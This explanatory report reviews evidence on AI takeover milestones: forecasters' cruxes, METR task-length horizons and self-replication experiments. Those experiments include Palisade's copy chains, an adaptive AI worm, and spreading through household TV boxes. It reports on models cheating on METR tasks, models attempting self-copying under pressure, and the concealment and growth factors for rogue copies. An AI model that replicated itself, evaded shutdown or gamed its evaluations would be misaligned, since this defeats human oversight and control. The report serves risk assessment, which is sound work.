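Participants seem to have pictured very different things by a "yes" to the replication question. Kim, a sceptic, would have raised their forecast from 0.02% to 5%, picturing a self-spreading AI that nobody could detect or hunt down. But Kim said this depended on whether the result was real or had only passed "a toy model threshold". James, another sceptic, thought that models might have the three abilities in a very weak form, and that a "yes" would lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

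Ume, from the concerned group, would have become far less worried, going from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a hostile system clever enough to evade shutdown would probably be clever enough to hide that ability in a test, so a system that openly showed these abilities would most likely share human goals. Others in the group were torn, because a "yes" would mean that dangerous AI was closer but also that testers were doing their job and governments might act.

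Blake's 15% was unusually high for a sceptic because Blake thought testers might push a model into the behaviour and then count it as a success. Blake would have gone "far, far lower" had the question required a model to do these things unprompted in the wild. Eve, also a sceptic, suspected that safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically passed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong thought instead that the criteria could be too hard to meet, since on one reading they required a frontier model to do work that would take a team of human engineers.

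Rosenberg and colleagues accept that this could distort their results. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while a doubtful person pictures one that only technically meets the criteria. They then report different updates even though they might react identically to the same event. Some of the disagreement in the table could therefore come from people picturing different events. Better wording would help, but it can't cover every way an event could happen.

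### Catastrophe and takeover

These forecasts were about extinction or permanent collapse, which is narrower than takeover. AI systems could take lasting control of a healthy, prosperous humanity without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive, at least at first. A milestone that made such takeovers seem more likely could leave someone's figure in the table unchanged, or even reduce it.

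A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised the same problem, estimating that extinction made up perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes. In their closest question to takeover, the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future and be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not regard this displacement as necessarily bad, and the commenter asked whether it would include people choosing to follow AI advisers that served their interests.

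Participants did not say how reaching a milestone would move these dates, so the results are better evidence about what would change people's minds on extinction than about whether a milestone tracks takeover capability. A sceptic whose estimate of extinction risk would stay at 0.1% might still accept that AI had become much more powerful, but expect its goals to be benign or people to be able to respond.

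### Questions that would move people more

Apart from the growth question, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, who work on giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change, which made this the most divergent crux in the study. Both groups were probably treating a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. Such questions are informative but not much use as milestones, because they don't specify what that evidence would be.

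McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 specialists and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly shift their estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction. They wrote 75 questions based on these interviews. Eight superforecasters then said how much each answer would change their estimate of that risk, and did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

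Nine of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison were more informative than every popular question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference despite the small sample. The highest-ranked question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It offered 6.3% of the maximum value of information, while the best popular question offered 0.28%. A well-known bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, offered 0.27%.

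As McCaslin and colleagues point out, people don't choose questions on forecasting websites for what the answers would reveal about extinction, so the comparison is a little unfair. Still, it suggests that the milestones attracting the most attention are poor evidence about the risk, at least for superforecasters. The five best interview questions were mostly about harm, dangerous technology or AI seeking power, though one was about revenue from deep learning. Specialists were more interested in advanced capabilities and in whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had also been more open to demonstrations of danger than to theoretical arguments.

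Unfortunately, such questions tend to resolve late. The second-ranked question concerned a "warning shot" in which AI systems deprive people of basic rights. It would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI kept 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricted the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. This is far closer to power over people than any coding test, but it gives much less warning, because an AI that can shut millions of voters out of an election already has some of the power that a milestone is supposed to reveal in advance.

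### How the early forecasts turned out

Most of the questions from 2023 concern 2030, but some older questions have begun to resolve. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected predictions in 2022 from 169 specialists and superforecasters, including the sceptics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

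Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

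These results favour the specialists, by a factor of nearly four for the Olympiad. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions was also not correlated with their views of long-run risk. This is a reason not to trust people's views on extinction just because they predict well in general. It is weaker evidence about whether people who are good at predicting AI in particular have better judgement about AI risk, since few of the resolved questions were about AI.

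Nobody yet knows whether people change their minds as they say they will. In 2023 concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet several lowered them within weeks when policymakers began to take AI risk seriously. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 339 specialists in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy make forecasts roughly every month. Following the same people as milestones arrive would be a better test than asking them to imagine how they would react.

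### Early arrivals, combinations and failures to arrive

Even a milestone that both sides expect can be informative if it comes much earlier or later than they thought. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration disagreed more about when AI would go badly than about whether it eventually would. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. But the concerned group gave 35% for the period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 7.6% for that period, 12% for the following century and 20% for after that. James said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about later centuries.

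A sceptic who thinks this way should respond to early milestones by bringing some of that later risk forward. The Olympiad result may be one such milestone, because it happened in 2025 and the median superforecaster had expected it in 2035. But a dated milestone is useful only if people disagree about the date. Sceptics thought it likely that AI would write long, bug-free programs by 2030, so they would learn little if it did so in 2029, though they might have learned more if it had done so in 2024.

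Several milestones together may also change minds more than any one of them. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes" on replication, and likewise after learning that AI had swung an election on its own. If the two were independent pieces of evidence, both together would take the sceptic to about 9%. They almost certainly aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. But some combinations could raise estimates by more than their separate effects combined, such as an AI that can both copy itself and earn the money to keep its copies running. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each question separately, so their results can't show how people would respond to several surprises at once. They found that no single question would close much of the gap, but several "yes" answers could still close a good deal of it.

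Finally, an expected milestone is informative when it doesn't happen. If AI still couldn't write long, bug-free programs by 2030, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 16%. The "no" that would bring Yael closer to Blake is informative for the same reason, because several more years of progress would not have produced a set of abilities that the concerned group had thought fairly likely.

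This kind of evidence builds up slowly, however, and depends on someone looking for it. Ume doubted that anyone would think it wise to test a really powerful model for replication in a sufficiently open environment. The question resolves "no" if no testing project reaches the conclusion by the deadline, even if that is because nobody ran a realistic enough test.

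## Tests of how long a task AI agents can complete

One much-discussed milestone is an AI agent finishing a job that would take a skilled person a month. Since 2025, METR has published a chart of how long a task the leading models can complete, and this milestone is a point on it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the chart but acknowledges how widely people use it, and quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

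### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is how long a task can take skilled humans and still be completed by an agent at a given success rate. METR noticed that agents often had the skills for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together. It also found that the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

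METR first measures how long tasks take people, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. If it has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

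An agent then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Human reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. Success rates tend to fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the h and β that best fit each agent's results. The 50% time horizon is h, and the 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

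A two-hour time horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can do, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. People often misread it as how long the agent can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares the professionals it timed to new hires or freelancers, because they had never seen the project before. Someone who knew the project well would probably finish sooner.

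An agent with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A worked example

*tdko's Shortform* (2025) notes that when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. These two figures determine the curve. Rearranging the 80% formula gives β = ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81. A 40-hour task is 17.5 times as long as the 50% horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + 17.5^0.81), or about 9%.

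The 9% prediction is weak evidence about what GPT-5 could do with a task that takes a working week. METR reported in March 2026 that none of its roughly 230 tasks took more than 30 hours, so the prediction depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the data. It is also sensitive to β. If β were 1.2 and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the prediction would be 3%.

The slope in turn depends heavily on results from very easy tasks. METR showed this by changing the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this raised its score, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

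### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number taking eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for those released since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about 17-fold for one that doubles every 89 days.

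Some of this apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
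| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's January 2026 estimates. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the time horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% and is included in the figure for Opus 4.6.

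Opus 4.6 surprised even people who expected the trend to continue. In January 2026 Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15. By March, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the horizon had more than doubled in under three months, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The interval was so wide because the best models now passed most of the tasks, which left METR with few that could tell them apart.

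The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in its figures for how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if those figures were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

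Equal steps on the chart may also not represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 minutes to 30, but become steadily more difficult outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the easier range in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably exaggerates progress in that period compared with what came after. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI has this problem, because none has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Task length has grown exponentially, but general ability could be growing faster or more slowly.

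### Running out of tasks

In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

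METR published a new set of tests on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and some that called for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are estimates, so "a week" is less exact than the hours on the old chart.

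If that pace continues, two more doublings will take the horizon from a working week to about a month by the middle of 2027. Anyone who accepts the trend should already expect this, much as both groups in the 2023 forecasting study expected long, bug-free programs. They would learn more if agents reached a month-long horizon on work very different from METR's tasks.

### Messier work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can check. In its 2025 paper, METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite. In later work, it judged agents' output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, and performance dropped substantially.

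Code, for example, can pass every test and still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) describes a check on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software. Maintainers of such projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. A time horizon based on whether maintainers would accept the work would be shorter.

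METR has also estimated time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth but very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so an AI that can complete week-long software tasks might manage only minutes-long tasks in another field. The recent acceleration may be limited to even fewer fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models by rewarding correct ones.

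The judgement tasks in METR's November update support the same conclusion. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast this ability is growing.

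Developers' own records show a large gap between well-defined tasks and real work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company published success rates on work its researchers had given to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on real research work, less than a tenth of the working-week horizon on METR's new chart. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

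*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. Naam puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, and calculates that extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are uncertain because METR had not measured the models on its original suite, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on a separate index of AI capability. Some of the tasks that employees assigned may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Still, only very large errors could close a thirtyfold gap, and OpenAI says that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

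### How closely long software tasks resemble a takeover

Three of the abilities that an AI might need for a takeover closely resemble METR's tasks: breaking into servers, keeping copies of itself running, and doing AI research. All three are largely technical work at a computer, where an error message often shows what to try next. METR's suite includes cybersecurity and machine learning tasks, though an average across the suite could hide a weakness in either.

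The suite is a poorer guide to planning over months or years. METR excludes work that is easy to split up, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long horizon therefore shows that an agent can keep track of what it has tried and build on it. But METR has chosen the goal, made sure the task is possible and provided what the agent needs. An AI plotting against a government would have to choose its own goals along the way, without knowing what the security services had discovered or which of its allies would keep their promises.

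In METR's tasks, nobody is trying to stop the agent. A faulty program stays the same while the agent works on it, but a company that notices an intruder may disconnect its machines and change every password. An AI trying to take power would also often get slower feedback. An agent can run its code and see within seconds whether it works, but an AI trying to build a political coalition might wait months to find out. Strategy games test more of the skills such an AI would need, because they have opponents and hidden information.

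An agent in METR's tests also loses nothing by failing, whereas an AI that tried to seize a data centre and failed might never get another chance. The success rate an AI would need therefore depends on the consequences of failure. An AI attacking thousands of servers could do well with a 9% success rate, because it would need only some of the attacks to work. But if a plan had ten steps and a failure at any of them would expose it, an 80% chance of success at each step would give only an 11% chance overall. For such steps, a 99% horizon would be more relevant than a 50% one, and it can be much shorter. GPT-5's curve implies a 99% horizon of only about 30 seconds, though this is a rough indication. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

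### Why the trend could still matter

Long plans can often be broken into shorter jobs, as when a power station is built by many workers whose individual tasks are each shorter than the project. A group of AI agents might similarly carry out a plan lasting years even if none of them could handle a task longer than a week, provided that they could divide the work and check each other's results. METR's tests don't measure how well agents do this, so the results might understate how ambitious a project a group of agents could complete.

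The trend matters more directly for AI research, much of which is software and machine learning work. Researchers doing this work can repeat a failed experiment and often have a numerical score to improve. METR's tasks are fairly similar to this work because of the same features that make them unlike a struggle for power. If AI takes over most AI research, it could speed up the development of systems with the abilities METR's tasks leave out, such as persuasion and strategy.

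There is some evidence that this is beginning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

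Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have boosted researchers' labour by much more. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so for AI to cause the doubling, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the boost to labour must be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find over time, which raises her estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

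Time horizons don't clearly show the same acceleration. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update is no shorter than the 89 days it calculated in January for models released since 2024. METR's two test suites contain different tasks, and the report on Anthropic covers a single company, so the results don't contradict each other. But if AI research is now speeding itself up, the doubling time should eventually shrink, and a horizon of a month well before the middle of 2027 would be evidence of this. The need for human judgement could still hold research back, because people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and METR's staff haven't yet received an AI-designed test they would use.

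## Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves and keep running

Much of self-replication resembles METR's tasks, but an AI spreading without permission would also have to find computers and keep hold of them.

Replication has six stages. An AI must obtain a model's weights, get access to a computer that can run them, and install and start the copy. The copy must then keep running even if people try to remove it, pay for its computing power or steal it, and repeat the process. None of the experiments below tested all six stages in one run, and the testers always supplied part of what an AI would need.

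### Early tests

The agents that ARC Evals tested in 2023 completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, which was good evidence that they could not replicate themselves.

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai later reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. The group counted a run as successful if it produced a separate, working copy that stayed running. Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate for the group's agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, but point out that the agent already had access to the target computer. The Fudan work therefore mainly tested installing and running a copy, which is routine work for a system administrator. It did not test the harder step of gaining access to a computer.

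RepliBench, which UK AISI published in 2025, covered more stages but tested them separately. Its 86 tasks involve obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on new computers and keeping them there for long periods. UK AISI concluded that the five models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many components and were improving quickly.

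Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. A model needs a success rate of only about 7% per attempt to achieve that. This might be enough for an AI that can retry freely, but not for one that people would discover after its first failure.

### Palisade's copies of copies

In Palisade's May 2026 experiment, a single run covered every stage from gaining access to a computer to starting the copy, but the researchers supplied a target computer with suitable graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. They didn't test whether copies could survive attempts to remove them or earn enough money to cover their costs.

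The best result was 81%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Nine months earlier, Claude Opus 4 had managed 6%. Palisade's record of each step shows where the improvement came from:

| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
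| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Even the oldest of these models broke in every time, so the improvement came entirely from copying and installing. OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy, and neither did GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 produced one in 12 of 36 runs (33%). The hacking was too easy to separate the models, so the experiment is much better evidence of progress in setting up AI software than of progress in hacking.

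The samples are small. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. If refusals count as failures, the measured rate drops to 72% for Opus 4.6 and 15% for GPT-5.4.

The 81% also applies only to the first copy. Opus 4.6 was installing a version of Qwen, so Qwen would have to make the next copy. Qwen succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. For the later targets, the researchers started each run from a saved copy of an earlier success. If Qwen had needed to get through all three targets without a retry, it would have succeeded about once in a thousand tries.

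A smaller and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, did complete an unbroken chain. The researchers gave it one instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India, all in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment. The model succeeded against the first target 33% of the time, which would imply about a 4% chance of three successes in a row, so the run shows only that such a chain is possible.

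### A worm on a simulated company network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested repeated self-copying on a larger scale. They released an AI worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, built to resemble a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, and left the worm alone for seven days. Over 15 runs, the worm on average gained administrator control of 23 machines and spread to 20 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

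Unlike Palisade's agents, the worm had to find its own targets, but each machine had at least one planted weakness and none had defensive software. The worm used an openly available model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single GPU and made frequent mistakes. Only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. The worm still spread widely because different copies kept retrying the machines that earlier attempts had failed to take over.

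The researchers also gave the worm tools that handled most of the installation, because the model kept making errors without them. With these tools, the worm started a copy of itself on 88% of the machines it controlled.

In the main experiment, the worm copied only its agent software. The researchers had too few GPUs to give each network its own, so all the copies queried models running on a shared pool. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single machine. In a separate test, the worm also had to install and run the model, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

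### Anthropic's television boxes

Both experiments relied on machines with powerful GPUs, which are scarce and often closely watched. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether AI could spread through cheap household devices instead. Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic, and their paper is the October research that critics faulted for using target machines without passwords.

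In one test, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers themselves split a larger model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 Android television boxes costing $55 each. It ran at only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or fewer than 20 words a minute, according to *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

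The third test was the closest to full replication. GLM-5.2, a much more capable model, had to spread an AI model through a network of eight simulated Android devices, starting from one where the researchers had already placed the necessary software. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other.

However, GLM-5.2 was installing Llama 3.1-8B, a far smaller and older model, rather than a copy of itself, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiment did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The critics are right about this. Cutting off access to GLM-5.2 would probably have stopped the spread, because smaller models could do the individual steps but often failed when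 combining them.

Zhou and Freeman's warning instead depends on a projection of small models' progress. They treat GLM-5.2's general ability as the level a model needs to replicate, and measure it with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up their weights) have been gaining about 13.7 points a year on this index. At that rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, now weeks away. Zhou and Freeman conclude that small self-replicating models may be possible soon after.

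The trend in general ability fits a straight line closely, but the evidence linking general ability to replication is much weaker. It comes from simplified tests, including only five runs with GLM-5.2. A small model could match GLM-5.2's score on the index and still be worse at long sequences of steps, where small models now fail. It would also work very slowly on the television boxes. The researchers estimate that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set up one more copy on them, and Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51.

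However, copies might get better with practice. Qwen3.5-9B initially set up a model successfully in 45% of attempts. With notes from earlier failed attempts, its success rate rose to between 61% and 84% without retraining. Access to advice from Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, because the small model couldn't identify useful questions.

The table shows which stages each of these studies tested.

| Stage | UK AISI | Air and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Zhou and Freeman |
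|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | Separate tasks | Supplied on the first machine | Supplied | Supplied on the first device |
| Getting a computer | Separate tasks | Tested on a named target with a planted weakness | Tested on a network full of planted weaknesses | Tested on devices without passwords |
| Installing and running | Separate tasks | Tested | Tested with ready-made tools; model installed only in a separate test | Tested, but with a weaker model than the one in control |
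| Persisting | Separate tasks | Not tested | Seven days with no defenders | Not tested |
| Paying | Separate tasks with simulated services | Not tested | Not tested (stolen computing power) | Not tested |
| Repeating | Not tested | Up to three times | Up to seven generations | Across eight devices |

### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that the researchers planted the weaknesses the models exploited. Air and colleagues reply that AI hacking is improving separately, and that their main contribution is about what happens after a break-in. That is reasonable, since their results vary mostly in the later steps. Guan and colleagues chose weaknesses from official lists of flaws that are common or that attackers are actively using. They accept that real networks would have far fewer vulnerable machines, so their results show what the worm can do with realistic flaws but not how often it would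 find them.

The lack of defenders is a more serious problem. Specialists told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights around a company's network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI move such files routinely, and that their agents transferred the files in several ways, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. They also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, whereas making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. But that median comes from ordinary intrusions, many of them by people trying to stay hidden. A worm that copies 119 gigabytes every hour might be much easier to notice. None of the experiments measured how quickly defenders would detect the copying.

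Another objection is that the only models that spread were ones anyone can download. A leading closed model such as Claude would first have to steal its own weights from its developer, and would then need far more powerful hardware. One of Live Science's specialists considers this infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. Air and colleagues agree that these are additional barriers, but suggest that such a model could send out a smaller one in its place. This would solve the hardware problem, but a smaller model such as Qwen would be less capable and might not share the larger one's goals, so the larger model couldn't count on its help.

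Finally, the threat looks a lot like ordinary malware, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls it "less novel than it seems". Guan and colleagues answer that an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by fixing the flaws those attacks exploit. Their worm adapted its attacks to each machine. In 41 of 67 attempts, it took full control of machines with flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended, though it used published information about those flaws. Zhou and Freeman likewise argue that an AI could work out how to use an unfamiliar device.

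These advantages would make an AI worm harder to stop, but even a very destructive worm would not necessarily give anyone power over people. NotPetya, for example, caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017.

### Whether a population of copies could survive and grow

Air and colleagues write that AI could start spreading either because a person releases it deliberately or because it acts on its own initiative. The second case is close to what METR in 2024 called *rogue replication*, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Only this case requires an AI with a tendency to replicate, and the evidence for such a tendency is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure and given access to a group of servers. But UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025.

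In either case, the population grows only if each copy produces more than one successor, on average, before somebody removes it. If a copy makes n attempts before its removal and each succeeds with probability p, the condition is

n × p > 1

Qwen succeeded in 6% of its attempts against Palisade's third target. At that rate, a copy would need at least 17 attempts to leave one successor on average. If it made one attempt an hour and ran for ten days, it would make 240 attempts and leave about 14 successors. The population would then grow very quickly, provided that another easy target was always available. If finding a suitable target took a day, the copy would make only ten attempts and leave 0.6 successors on average, and the population would die out.

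The experiments give reasonable estimates of p on easy targets but almost no information about n, which depends on how many targets are available and how quickly people remove the copies. Both factors would also change during an outbreak, as people fixed the weaknesses the copies were using and looked for the rest.

In Guan and colleagues' network, the number of infected machines rose roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as only difficult targets remained. If every copy had been producing new copies at a steady rate, growth would have accelerated. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show acceleration, since the worm soon began to run out of targets.

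Household devices are a different case because there are many more of them and their owners rarely check them. A criminal network called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate that this many boxes could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Their combined computing power would equal that of only 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour.

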